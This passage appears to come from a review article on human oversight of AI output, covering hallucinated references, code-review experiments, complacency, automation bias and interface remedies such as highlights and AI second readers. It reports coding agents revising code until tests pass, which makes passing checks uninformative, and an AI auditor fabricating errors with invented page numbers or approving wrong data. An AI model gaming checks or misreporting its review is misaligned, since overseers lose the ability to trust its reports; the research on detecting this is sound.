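| Own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

Both kinds of search lowered the ratings of hallucinations but not of genuine answers. The rating gap between genuine answers and minor hallucinations grew from 0.32 points to 0.62 when search results appeared beside the answer, and to 0.74 when people searched for themselves. People had become better at telling the answers apart, not just more suspicious. Searching for themselves also made them rate genuine answers as more accurate, which could help an organisation whose reviewers waste time on false alarms.

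The improvement was still modest. About nine in ten of the search results the researchers examined contained a correct answer, but minor hallucinations received average ratings above the middle of the scale. Some people may not have read the results closely, and others may not have noticed that a result contradicted a detail in the answer. A reviewer who looks up an answer has to compare two texts, and people can miss differences between them.

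Nahar and colleagues also found that people who said they enjoyed analytical thinking more gave lower ratings to major hallucinations, but not to minor ones. This is only a correlation, and someone who enjoys thinking may not take care over a particular answer. Still, it fits the idea that a thoughtful reader can reject an absurd claim from general knowledge but needs the facts to reject a plausible one.

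The third group had to search, so the experiment does not show how often people would choose to. In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) observed more natural behaviour. Sixteen academic researchers thought aloud as they each spent half an hour using AI tools for a task they had already planned, such as finding literature or summarising a paper. They did not know beforehand that the study was about verification.

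None of the participants who used Google's Gemini tried its function for double-checking answers. The tools also made checking harder than necessary. ChatGPT sometimes gave no references, and both ChatGPT and Perplexity listed more sources than they cited in the text. A person checking one claim may then have to search several documents for its source, which may not be among them. The study had only 16 participants, too few to show how common such problems are.

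A reviewer who looks up a reference has to check that its title and authors match the paper its identifier opens, because many of the fabricated references that Topaz and colleagues found had identifiers belonging to other papers. Even a complete match shows only that the paper exists. Williams lists misquoted sources and misstated court rulings as well as invented cases, and to catch a misquotation or misstatement, a lawyer has to read the relevant passage.

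### What looking things up costs

Checking whether a reference exists might take two minutes, and whether that is worth the time depends on how likely the reference is to be fabricated and how much harm it would do if it were. Topaz and colleagues identified about one fabricated reference in every 24,000 they checked. At that rate, a person checking by hand would need about 800 hours to find one. Zhao and colleagues estimated a rate of 0.27% for the same archive, which would reduce the time to about 12 hours. If 5% of the references in an AI-written list were fabricated, the same person would find one about every 40 minutes.

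It therefore helps to know which references came from an AI system. Knowing only that the authors used AI somewhere in the paper narrows the search very little, because an analysis cited in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* found signs of AI-assisted writing in an estimated 89% of biomedical papers from late 2025.

Reviewers can save time by checking only a few references. If k of N references are fabricated and the reviewer checks s of them at random, the probability of finding none of the fabricated ones is:

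P(none found) = (N − k)/N × (N − k − 1)/(N − 1) × … (s factors in all)

The article on urinary surgery had 30 references, 18 of them fabricated. For a reviewer who checked three:

12/30 × 11/29 × 10/28 ≈ 5%

A spot check would almost certainly have exposed that article, but the affected papers in the *Lancet* study contained an average of only 1.4 fabricated references each. If one of 30 references is fabricated, a reviewer who checks three will miss it 90% of the time. Spot checks are better suited to identifying lists that nobody verified at all. Finding one fabricated reference is a strong reason to check the others.

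Looking for omissions usually takes longer, because the reviewer has to read the source. The clinicians in the study by Bedi and colleagues took about 8.4 seconds per source sentence, including time spent on the summary. At that pace, reviewing a summary of one of the 359-sentence hospital records would take about 50 minutes. An employer who introduced AI summaries to save doctors from reading the whole record is unlikely to allow that much time.

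A reviewer looking for omissions can read a hospital record to the end, but a lawyer checking whether a brief has left out an important precedent has no single document to compare it with. The lawyer has to repeat the legal research that the AI tool was supposed to save. Williams reports that one New York judge sees such omissions as a major problem with AI-generated filings, which may cite real cases but omit the decisions that bind the court.

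## When reviewers stop checking, and why they feel sure

Suppose Maria Keller's doctor opens her record, corrects the losartan dose in the draft from 50 mg to 25 mg, and signs it without noticing that the draft omits her penicillin allergy. The doctor stopped looking after finding one error. Another doctor might stop because the software shows a green tick beside "50 mg", although the tick means only that 50 mg is a permitted dose. A third might never open the record because the last two hundred drafts were accurate.

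All three may feel sure that the note is right. In experiments, programmers felt almost as confident about errors they had missed as about ones they had caught.

### After the first error

Radiology researchers noticed in the 1960s that people who find one abnormality in an image are more likely to miss another. They called this "satisfaction of search" because they thought people felt satisfied after the first find and stopped looking. As Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021) explain in *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”*, psychologists have since renamed the effect "subsequent search misses", and stopping early is only one of several proposed causes. The first find may also lead people to look for similar things, or take up attention and memory they need to find the next one.

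The newest evidence supports the early-stopping explanation. In *Satisfaction of search*, Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026) had people search photographs of forests for semi-transparent faces. Each photograph contained zero, one or two faces, some much fainter than others. The same faint face appeared alone for some people and with an easy-to-see one for others.

| | Faint face found when alone | Faint face found beside an easy one |
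|---|---|---|
| 60 people without radiology training | 58% | 48% |
| 18 radiologists | 69% | 50% |

People in the larger group searched for an average of 16.5 seconds when they missed a faint face that was alone. When they found the easy face but missed the faint one, they searched for only 12.8 seconds, not counting the time they spent reporting the easy face. People who tended to stop sooner after finding an easy face also lost more accuracy on faint ones, though the correlation was modest (−0.32). Participants had to average no more than 30 seconds per picture, which may have encouraged them to stop.

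Early stopping can't explain every such miss. Adamo and colleagues describe a study of chest X-rays in which radiologists had looked at about 90% of the abnormalities they missed. Those were look-but-fail-to-see errors, and a longer search might not have prevented them.

It is less clear whether finding one error makes people miss others in text or code. In *Primers or Reminders?* (Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli, 2020), 85 programmers reviewed code, and some of them could see a colleague's comment about a bug. If the comment was about a type of bug that reviewers rarely think of, the programmers who saw it were more likely to find another of the same type. They were no less likely to find other types. However, the programmers had not found the first bug themselves, so they may not have felt that their work was done.

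A longer list of other people's findings may influence reviewers more. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had 29 programmers review short programs with planted problems, sometimes starting from a ChatGPT review. Programmers who had the AI review kept 89% of its points and concentrated on the places it mentioned. They reported more minor problems than programmers working alone, but did not report a greater number of serious ones, and they saved no time.

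### A passed check and a good record

A passed check is evidence that an AI's output is right, but its strength depends on how many wrong outputs would also pass. Let p be the share of outputs that are wrong and m the share of wrong outputs that pass. If every correct output passes, then:

P(wrong | passed) = (p × m) / (p × m + 1 − p)

If 10% of programs are wrong and half of those pass the tests, the chance that a passing program is wrong is 0.05 / 0.95, or about 5%. But coding agents (AI systems that write and edit code with little supervision) can run the tests and revise the code until it passes. If the reviewer then runs the same tests, every wrong program passes, and the chance of an error is still 10%. The reviewer sees the same passing result in both cases. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite research in which experienced programmers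 assumed that code was correct because it had passed its tests.

A machine's good record can also lead people to stop checking, even when they have no evidence about the output in front of them. Complacency means monitoring a machine less because it has worked well so far, as when a doctor stops opening Keller's record after many good drafts. Automation bias means relying on the machine's output in place of one's own checking, as when a doctor half remembers choosing 25 mg but defers to the draft's 50 mg. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, links both to how people use their attention.

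When errors are rare, people need stronger evidence before they call something an error. Complacency is a different problem, because a complacent reviewer may never see that evidence. For *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues interviewed 12 people. One regular AI user said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Others said that they checked less when they were in a hurry or when little was at stake.

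### Thirty-six programmers and a coding agent

Dissanayake and colleagues then tested what people do when an AI's code passes a check but is wrong. Thirty-six people with at least basic knowledge of Python programming each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect that made the provided check fail, and in two it had a silent defect, which passed the check. The researchers warned in the instructions that the check covered only basic functions and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement. Participants could read and edit the code, run it with their own examples and question the agent.

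One result was lost, which left 71 tasks with silent defects. Participants fixed 28 of these defects (39%), but the rate varied greatly between tasks.

| What the code should do | Silent defect | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping classes in a timetable | Also merges back-to-back classes | 1 of 12 (8%) |
| List who attended each class | Leaves people out of their second class | 3 of 12 (25%) |
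| Report each machine's current status | Uses the first reading in the list, not the latest | 4 of 12 (33%) |
| Put a waiting list in order | Uses a person's first listed request, not the earliest | 5 of 11 (45%) |
| Merge duplicate labels | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | 6 of 12 (50%) |
| Add up members' bills | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 (75%) |

The overall rate therefore depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Most people know that a refund should reduce a bill, which may have helped reviewers catch the refund defect. The timetable defect was a single wrong comparison in the code, "less than or equal to" instead of "less than", and showed up only if one class ended exactly when the next began.

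The researchers also traced how far participants got in each task, using their messages to the agent, the examples they ran and their edits. The 43 misses break down as follows.

| What the participant did | Misses |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required check | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a particular requirement, but not one that exposed the defect | 5 |
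| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it | 4 |

In 29 of the 43 cases, participants did not test any particular requirement, though most did some extra checking. One participant ran some tests as well as the required check and said afterwards, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct." For the billing task, a useful test was to enter a charge and an equal refund and see whether the total came to zero. Rerunning the supplied example might not have revealed anything. When participants produced evidence of a defect, they recognised it in 30 of 35 cases.

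Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Longer checking may have helped, but people who found a defect also needed time to fix it and test the new code, which accounts for part of the difference. Time spent on a task also didn't reliably predict whether people caught its defect. They averaged 6.1 minutes on the billing task, where they caught the defect most often, and 8.7 minutes on the timetable, where they caught it least often.

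Detection seemed to improve briefly after a visible failure. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the next task, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. This fits the idea that one success is enough to restore complacency, but the 11 tasks came from only six people, and the two groups had different mixes of tasks. The difference remained significant after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty.

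The counts may also be slightly off. They add up to 13 of 35, but elsewhere the paper gives the catch rate after a visible failure as 40%, which would be 14 of 35. If the extra catch belonged to the smaller group, that group's result would be 2 of 11, and the difference between the groups would no longer be statistically significant (p of about 0.14 on Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples).

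Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first half of the session and 18 of 35 in the second, after they had seen the results of their first three tasks. They became more likely to recognise a defect, but no more likely to do extra checking. Practice could explain some of the improvement, because no comparison group continued without seeing its results.

Programming skill also mattered. The six beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, while the seven advanced programmers fixed 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

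### Why people feel sure

After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that their program met all the requirements. In 34 of the 43 cases where they had missed a silent defect, they chose 4 or 5. In the first half of the session, average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they had not, so the ratings were little help in telling whether a defect had been fixed.

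Some of this confidence may have been reasonable at first. Half of the programs that initially passed the check were wrong, probably a far higher share than participants had met in their ordinary work. If nearly all the passing code a person has seen was correct, a confidence rating of 4 is sensible. But after participants had seen their first results, their average confidence on tasks with silent defects fell only from 4.17 to 4.09. Some had reason to feel surer in the second half, since they were catching more defects.

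Asking participants how thoroughly they had checked was more informative. They rated their thoroughness 4.14 out of 5 on average when they caught a silent defect and 3.49 when they missed it. The rating worked best for comparing one person's tasks with each other, because people used the scale differently. A reviewer's remark that "I checked this one less carefully than usual" may therefore be more informative than "I'm sure it's right".

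*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) reports a similar gap between confidence and accuracy. In the study, 86 programmers judged AI-written assertions, which are lines of code stating what must be true of a program's result. They accepted 74% of the right assertions but rejected only 49% of the wrong ones, and their average confidence was about 4 out of 5 for both kinds of assertion. With a wrong assertion as the signal, these rates give a d′ of about 0.6 and a criterion of about 0.3, so the programmers were poor at telling right assertions from wrong ones and leaned towards accepting them.

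Written explanations of the assertions did not improve accuracy overall. Inaccurate or incomplete explanations raised average confidence from 3.99 with no explanation to 4.25, and lowered accuracy compared with good explanations.

People also expect to notice more than they do. In 2000, Levin and colleagues named one form of this "change blindness blindness", the tendency to overestimate how well people detect changes. It probably arises partly because people who are asked whether they would notice a change already know what will change. They imagine looking straight at it, whereas the person in the experiment has to find it. Everyday experience does little to correct the mistake, because people seldom learn what they missed.

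Even learning about one miss may not make people more cautious about others. *Differential Effects of Experience and Information Cues on Metacognitive Judgments* (2021) asked people to predict how often others would notice a change. Their predictions were not significantly different whether they had just experienced missing a different change or noticing one. A doctor who learns that they missed a wrong dose may therefore check doses more carefully but still feel sure they would notice a missing allergy.

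People are not always overconfident, though. In *Metacognitive monitoring and control in visual change detection* (2017), people detected changes about 75% of the time, and their confidence generally matched their accuracy. However, they were judging answers they had just given in a task about detecting changes, and they were less confident when nothing had changed. A reviewer who finds nothing wrong could also treat that as weak evidence that a draft is correct, but a passed check or a long run of good drafts gives them a reason to feel sure.

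### When skimming makes sense

Careful checking also takes time that reviewers could spend on something more useful. If an AI system is nearly always right, a reviewer who skims its work may be making a sensible choice. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) reports a survey of 192 people, some of whom said they trusted AI answers less when more was at stake.

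Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, gives a formal version of this argument. Suppose that a draft contains at most one serious error, and that finding it takes an average of κ minutes of checking. Fixing it now takes R minutes, and dealing with it later would take c minutes. If q is the probability that the draft contains an error, the first minute of checking has roughly a q/κ chance of finding it, which would save c − R minutes. That minute is therefore worth spending only if:

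q > κ / (c − R)

In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, R is 10 and c is 600. The threshold is then 5/590, or about 0.85%. If fewer drafts than that contain an error, checking costs more time than it saves. Above the threshold, the best checking time is:

V = κ × ln(q / threshold)

This comes to 5 × ln(5/0.85), or about 9 minutes, for drafts that are wrong 5% of the time, and less than one minute for drafts that are wrong 1% of the time. By this reasoning, a reviewer who still spends nine minutes on each draft after the system improves is wasting most of that time.

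The argument applies to the programmers too. A bug in their programs would have harmed nobody, and the researchers paid them for their time. One programmer said the tasks "felt low stakes" and that they would have checked more if the work had been more serious.

The calculation depends on the error rate, which reviewers can no longer observe once they stop checking. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.85%, someone would have to check 352 drafts thoroughly and find no errors. Underestimating the rate also wastes more time than overestimating it. In Lijo's example, a reviewer who thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are can save about 12 minutes of their own time per draft but lose about 33 minutes overall, once someone deals with the extra errors. A reviewer who thinks errors are ten times more common than they are loses only about 7 minutes. Reviewers who are unsure of the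 rate should therefore check somewhat more than their best guess suggests.

The best evidence for the benign view comes from a software company whose chief technology officer told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's programmers from January 2024 to April 2026. Output per active programmer, measured in pull requests (proposed changes to the code), doubled. Human review declined, and automated review took over much of the work.

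| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. It should have risen if the missing human reviews had been catching many serious bugs. Programmers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps many of the old reviews had added little, or the AI tools caught what people used to catch.

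But programmers can reverse a change because of a bug only if someone has found the bug. Suppose 2% of changes used to contain a serious bug, and half of these bugs were found and led to a reversal. Now suppose 3% contain one, but only a third are found because fewer people read the code. The company would reverse 1% of its changes in both cases, but the share with an undiscovered serious bug would double from 1% to 2%. As He and colleagues acknowledge, their measures miss defects and cannot rule out a loss of quality. They take the results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which is a narrower claim than saying the lost reviews did not matter.

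### Unwilling or unable

Better incentives would help only if reviewers miss errors because they choose not to look, rather than because they can't find them. Existing studies give some support to both explanations. Kaufman and Murali's participants had no task other than judging the assertions, yet they accepted half of the wrong ones, which suggests that many did not know how to find the fault. But in 23 of the misses in the agent study, people did only general checks, which could have been because they made little effort, didn't know what to test, or believed they had done enough.

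Researchers could separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time. They could pay some participants for each defect they catch and deduct money for each correct program they flag, so that nobody profits from flagging everything. If people had been skimming because careful work wasn't worth the effort, they should catch more defects when paid.

Forced inspection would test whether people recognise an error when the evidence is in front of them. In the billing task, everyone would have to run the example with a charge and an equal refund and look at the total. Participants who produced such evidence themselves usually recognised the defect, but they had already thought of a useful test. People who were told which test to run might do worse.

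Cueing would mean telling participants that the program contains a defect, or that the problem concerns refunds. If they then find it quickly, they had the skill but did not know where to look. This was true of the radiologists who saw the breast mass only when it was on their list. Cues can also change how hard people search. *Great expectations* (2021) reports that small differences in the initial instructions greatly affected how people searched when they got no feedback. Researchers should therefore compare a cue that names only the type of error with an equally urgent but less specific one, such as "this program contains a defect".

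Suppose that separate groups check the same 100 silent defects, with these results:

| Conditions | Defects caught |
|---|---|
| Ordinary review | 40 |
| Payment | 50 |
| Payment and a cue about the type of error | 75 |
| Payment, the cue and a forced test that exposes the defect | 90 |

Of the 60 ordinary misses, about 10 would then be due to low motivation, another 25 to not knowing what to look for, and 15 to not producing the right evidence. In the last 10, people would have had the evidence in front of them and still not recognised the defect. The split would depend partly on the order in which the researchers added the conditions, because people who already know what to look for may need less encouragement to look.

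## Changing what reviewers are shown and asked to do

A remedy has to suit the reason for the miss. The AI's draft doesn't mention Maria Keller's penicillin allergy, so telling her doctor to read it more carefully would not reveal the omission, but a list of facts that every such note must contain might. Most of the obvious remedies come from research on perception, and researchers have tried only some of them on people reviewing AI output.

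### One kind of error at a time

People who concentrate on one task overlook things outside it, so a reviewer could read a draft several times, checking only figures the first time, then names, then sources. The best support comes from a study in which radiologists almost never missed a breast mass when it was on their list of possible findings. That study used scans, so we can only infer that separate readings would help with AI drafts.

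Without assigned passes, reviewers choose what to look for, and their opinion of AI can influence the choice. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), 12 of 32 participants looked for different things when a label said that a language model had written the code they were reviewing. Those who trusted AI expected fewer logic errors and concentrated on readability and coding conventions, while those who distrusted it looked for logic errors. If reviewers were assigned a pass for logic errors, both groups would check for them.

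However, reviewers on each pass can miss errors they were not asked to look for. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) cites a study in which 11 of 12 ophthalmologists missed signs of iron toxicity after being asked to rule out melanoma. Similarly, a reviewer who checks only figures, names and sources could pass a sentence that has lost the word "not". The last pass should therefore be done without a set list of things to check, preferably by someone who has not just been checking numbers.

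Some evidence from AI reviewers suggests that detailed instructions help. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* compared a one-sentence request for a referee report with 978 lines of instructions on how to check citations, mathematics, numbers and general problems. With the long version, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 37% of the errors planted in astrophysics papers, up from 12%, and Claude Opus 4.7 caught 53%, up from 37%. GPT-5.5, which already caught about 60% with the short version, hardly improved. People can't keep 978 lines in mind, so a human checklist would have to be far shorter.

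### Marking what changed between versions

Software that marks every difference between two versions of a text draws attention to each change, as movement did in the flicker experiment when the blanks were left out. Its value for reviewing AI revisions is inferred from such experiments, but the inference is fairly safe.

The marks help less when the AI has rewritten most of the text. In the friendlier letter to Keller, nearly every phrase is new, so "six weeks" would be one coloured passage among many. The doctor could ask the AI to change only the sentences that need it. The software could also list only the changes to names, figures, negations and words such as "probably". For that letter the list would have three entries: "Maria" added, "probably" removed, and "four" changed to "six".

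Ordinary comparison software is better suited to this job than a language model. Fox and colleagues cite AbsenceBench, a 2025 test that gave models an original document and an edited version together. On a measure that combines misses and false alarms, the models scored 86% to 99.5% for added text, but their scores fell by an average of 56.9% for deleted text.

### Comparing each claim with the source

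Reviewers can guard against semantic illusions by putting each claim beside the matching sentence in the source, so that they check it against the exact words instead of a rough memory. Nahar, Lee and colleagues partly tested this remedy on AI output. In their experiment, showing search results beside an AI answer modestly helped people tell true answers from false ones.

Checking against a long source can also produce false alarms. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), people marked errors in short texts by comparing them with longer sources. Experts then examined 20 marked passages for each type of error and found no error in slightly more than half. The paper suggests that people marked information as wrong when they could not quickly find it in the source.

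Linking each claim to its place in the source would shorten the reviewer's search, but could also make a wrong claim look supported. *HoT* (2025) tested a related idea, in which a model highlights the key facts in a question and the matching facts in its answer. The 63 participants checked answers faster with these highlights, but were less accurate when the answer was wrong. A highlight can show that the AI used a fact from the question without showing that it used the fact correctly. Similarly, a link from "losartan 50 mg" to the line about losartan in Keller's record would not show that the dose was right, so the doctor would still have to read the number in the record.

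### Showing how much support a text has

If people believe smooth text because it is easy to read, showing them the evidence might give them a better basis for judging it. Zhang and colleagues tested this in their September 2026 experiment with 81 people. Each person read three summaries, one of which appeared beside a panel that showed how many of its claims had support and named some sources.

With the panel, participants rated true summaries 8.08 out of 10 on average and fabricated ones 3.93, a gap of 4.15 points, compared with 1.66 for the AI label. The true and fabricated summaries again differed in topic, since the fabricated one shown with the panel was always about matcha. But topic seemed to shift ratings by only about a point elsewhere in the study, which is too little to explain the gap.

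The panel was always right, because the researchers set it by hand. They tested the automatic version separately on 200 AI answers, 41 of them false. Given a random true answer and a random false one, it scored the false one lower 53.5% of the time, barely better than chance. Counting supporting sources was no use by itself (47%), since popular misconceptions have plenty of sources. Asking the AI the same question five times and looking for contradictions worked slightly better (60%).

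The experiment therefore shows that people use a reliable signal when they have one. It doesn't show that the panel made them less susceptible to fluent writing, because they may simply have believed the panel. To find out, researchers could show some people an inaccurate panel and see whether they still notice anything odd in the text.

### Writing an answer before seeing the AI's

Reviewers who write their own answer before seeing the machine's have something to compare it with, which might reduce automation bias. Bad advice can do a lot of harm. Shin cites an experiment in which physicians given wrong advice on chest X-rays did about 40% worse than those given correct advice, whether the advice was labeled as coming from an AI or from a colleague.

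The programmers studied by Tufano and colleagues show what can happen when the machine goes first. Those who worked alone found a median of 50% of the planted problems. Those who started from a ChatGPT review, which already contained 42% of the problems on average, also ended with 50%. If they had still found half of the problems that ChatGPT missed, the total would have been:

0.42 + 0.58 × 0.50 = 71%

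They added only about 8 percentage points, or one in seven of the remaining problems. This calculation is rough because it mixes averages with medians and because the remaining problems may have been harder to find. But their reviews also covered only 371 different lines of code between them, compared with 484 for people working alone.

Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI's review only after the reviewer has submitted their own, but they did not test this. It suits code review, where the reviewer would have written comments anyway. But a doctor who had to write the whole note before seeing the AI's draft would gain nothing from the AI. Writing down only the four or five most important facts first would take about a minute, and might be enough to stop the doctor from deferring to the dose in the draft.

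### Highlighting doubtful passages

Readers often can't tell which parts of a long AI answer need checking. In *U-Lens* (2026), they looked for clues such as densely packed details or a conflict with something they already knew. Neither clue would expose the wrong dose in Keller's note. Some tools therefore colour the passages that seem most likely to be wrong. One common method uses the probability that the model gave to each word as it wrote:

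uncertainty = 1 − P(word | context)

Suppose the model had given "50" in the losartan dose a probability of 0.95. Its uncertainty would be 0.05, so the wrong dose would have no colour. In "She takes lisinopril", the model might have given "takes" a probability of only 0.4, because "is on" and "uses" would also fit. That harmless word would have an uncertainty of 0.6 and might be brightly coloured. The method marks uncertainty about wording as well as about facts, and it doesn't mark errors that the model gave a high probability.

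Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested such highlights on 192 people without medical jobs. Each person answered eight hard medical questions using AI answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw the plain answers, and another saw uncertain words in red. A third saw a diagram of the AI's argument with an uncertainty score for each step, and a fourth saw one score for the whole answer. Everyone could open links or search the web. In the last two columns of the table, a hit means rejecting a wrong answer, and a false alarm means rejecting a right one.

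| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 83% | 52% | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Uncertain words in red | 89% | 57% | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| A score for each step | 82% | 52% | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| One score for the answer | 77% | 55% | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The red words made people more willing to accept the AI's answer, right or wrong, and hardly changed their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. (A table in the paper gives slightly different acceptance rates, but they lead to the same conclusion.) Perhaps an answer with only a few red words looked safe, but the researchers did not test this. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups, so the lower d′ in the last row could be due to chance.

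People who saw the diagram opened links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people who saw plain answers, and searched the web on 25% instead of 34%. They searched about twice as often when the AI was wrong as when it was right, so they may have aimed their searches better, but their answers were no more accurate. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the scores to judge the answer and felt less need for outside evidence.

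Highlights did help professional translators in *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025). Twenty-four translators corrected machine translations from English, half of them into Italian and half into Dutch. The researchers had planted 13 serious errors, such as reversed numbers and negated statements. In each language, three translators worked without highlights, and the other nine each saw one of three kinds: passages that earlier translators had agreed needed changing, passages that a trained error detector picked out, or passages where the translation system itself was uncertain. Translators with highlights corrected 16–20% more of the planted errors.

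Sarti and colleagues also looked at edits outside the highlights, and at how much the translators without highlights had edited the same passages. The table uses their figures for the first kind of highlight, which was the most accurate.

| | Share of marked text edited | Share of other text edited |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch, highlights hidden | 28% | 11% |
| Dutch, highlights shown | 26% | 6% |
| Italian, highlights hidden | 18% | 3% |
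| Italian, highlights shown | 37% | 8% |

The Dutch translators who saw highlights edited the marked text about as much as colleagues who didn't, but changed only about half as much of the rest. The Italian translators who saw highlights edited both marked and unmarked text more. The other two kinds of highlight produced the same contrast between the languages. Each row represents only three people, so personal habits may explain part of the contrast. Edits also don't always correct errors, so the Dutch translators may simply have made fewer needless changes. Still, the Dutch results are what one would expect if highlights draw attention away from unmarked text.

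Most of the translators said the highlights had not influenced their edits or helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed. Several found the highlights distracting because they were often wrong. The results for the planted errors suggest that the translators underestimated how much the highlights helped, which is another reason not to judge a review tool by asking its users.

Whether highlights help overall depends on how many of the errors they cover. Let m be the share of errors inside the marks, and h the share of errors that a reviewer catches in each place:

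share caught = m × h<sub>inside</sub> + (1 − m) × h<sub>outside</sub>

Suppose a reviewer catches 40% of errors without highlights. With highlights, the reviewer catches 60% of the errors inside them but only 20% of the errors elsewhere. The reviewer then catches 50% of all errors if the highlights cover 75% of them, but only 36% if the highlights cover 40%. In this example, highlighting helps only if it covers more than half of the errors.

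Good detectors may do better than that. In *SHAM-Bench* (2026), an AI detector's marks overlapped with 74.9% of the passages that people had labelled as hallucinations (7,542 of 10,066). People had wrongly labelled 64% of the passages it missed. Excluding those would raise the coverage to about 89%, if the other labels were right. But any overlap counted as a success, and marks that were too short left out an average of 31 words. The hallucinations the detector did miss included overgeneralisations, unsupported details and claims credited to the wrong source, which are also hard for readers to notice.

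Highlighting may work worst on errors that a model makes consistently. Some tools ask a model for several answers and mark the points on which they differ. As *SpanUQ* (2026) explains, this method assigns the lowest uncertainty to a false claim that the model repeats every time. Readers may also reasonably assume that someone has checked the unmarked text. An interface could display a notice that nobody has, or hide the highlights until the reviewer has read the draft once. Hiding the highlights adapts the idea of having reviewers write their own answer first, and is equally untested.

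### AI as a second reader

A second AI system can read the draft and report possible errors to the human reviewer. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* tested 11 systems on 100 planted errors in November 2026. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all 11 together caught 93. If the systems had made independent mistakes, together they would almost certainly have caught all 100. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, such as a deleted statement that the authors had reported all their measures.

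Pooling also gives the human reviewer more to read. Together, the 11 systems produced 3,641 comments on the ten papers, or about 364 per paper, and caught an average of 9.3 planted errors per paper. Many comments were presumably duplicates, and others may have identified faults in the original papers. The study did not measure false positives, so the number of wrong comments is unknown. The rule for combining the systems' flags matters, as it does with several human reviewers.

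AI readers, like people, catch more errors when they have extra information. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, a system that had to retrieve and read the cited papers caught 47% of planted citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system caught more than 27%. It did not have a similar lead on machine-learning papers, perhaps because the other models had already been trained on that literature. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 79% of errors in numbers when it only read the papers and 91% when it could also run calculations. Most systems had false-positive rates below 10%.

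An AI reader can also leave out a danger because its instructions are too narrow. Shin gave four models 64 invented radiology cases, each with a lung nodule and a life-threatening emergency such as a collapsed lung under pressure. The models nearly always mentioned the emergency when asked for all important findings, but when asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, they mentioned it in only 8% to 53% of cases, depending on the model. They never mentioned it when told to report only the nodule, but that shows little more than that they followed the instruction. In a further test of 24 cases, a separate AI reader that was asked an open question reported every omitted finding. An AI that checks only the doses in Keller's note could likewise leave out the allergy, so a hospital should also have an AI check the note with an open question.

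AI readers can invent errors too. In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026) planted typos, reversed claims and absurd phrases in academic papers and asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to find them. It found 21 of 36 in the first two rounds but only 4 of 144 in the third. In the third round it also reported phrases that appeared in none of the papers, such as "telepathic squirrel", and gave page numbers for them.

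Parekh and colleagues attribute the collapse to larger batches, though they acknowledge that the model had to fetch the papers from the web and may have failed to open them. The second explanation seems more likely. In the second round, the model found 15 of 21 errors in a batch of seven papers. The third round used batches of eight, and one extra paper is unlikely to have made such a difference.

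Software can reject many invented findings by checking whether the quoted words appear in the draft. That check doesn't help when the AI wrongly approves something. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025), an AI checked a table of data from ten documents after researchers had put errors into it. It approved nine of ten wrong publication dates, all seven wrong descriptions of a study's objective and three of four random pieces of text. It also missed every entry that the researchers had moved to the wrong row or column. It cited page numbers as the source for two of the random texts, and a reviewer who saw them could reasonably think that someone had found the passage.

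### Turning missing facts into questions

Fox and colleagues studied why AI readers miss omissions. They made pairs of clinical notes, one complete and one with a single flaw, and had AI judges compare each note with the transcript of the consultation. They calculated how often a judge gave the flawed note the lower score, counting ties as half, so chance is 0.5. Across eight versions of the judge, this rate was 0.79 to 0.94 when the flaw was an added or altered detail, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission.

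Changing the wording, using a ten-point scale and asking the same judge eight times made little difference. When judges giving yes-or-no answers were asked whether the note was complete as well as accurate, they flagged about 40% of notes with omissions but also 32% of complete ones, so the question mostly made them more likely to flag any note.

What did help was to replace "Is anything missing?" with a series of specific questions. One version works as follows:

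1. An AI model reads only the transcript and lists the medically important facts, about 39 per consultation.
2. A second step removes duplicates and unsupported facts, and grades how serious each omission would be.
3. The judge looks for each remaining fact in the note and says whether it is there.
4. The system flags the note if an important fact is missing, and names the fact.

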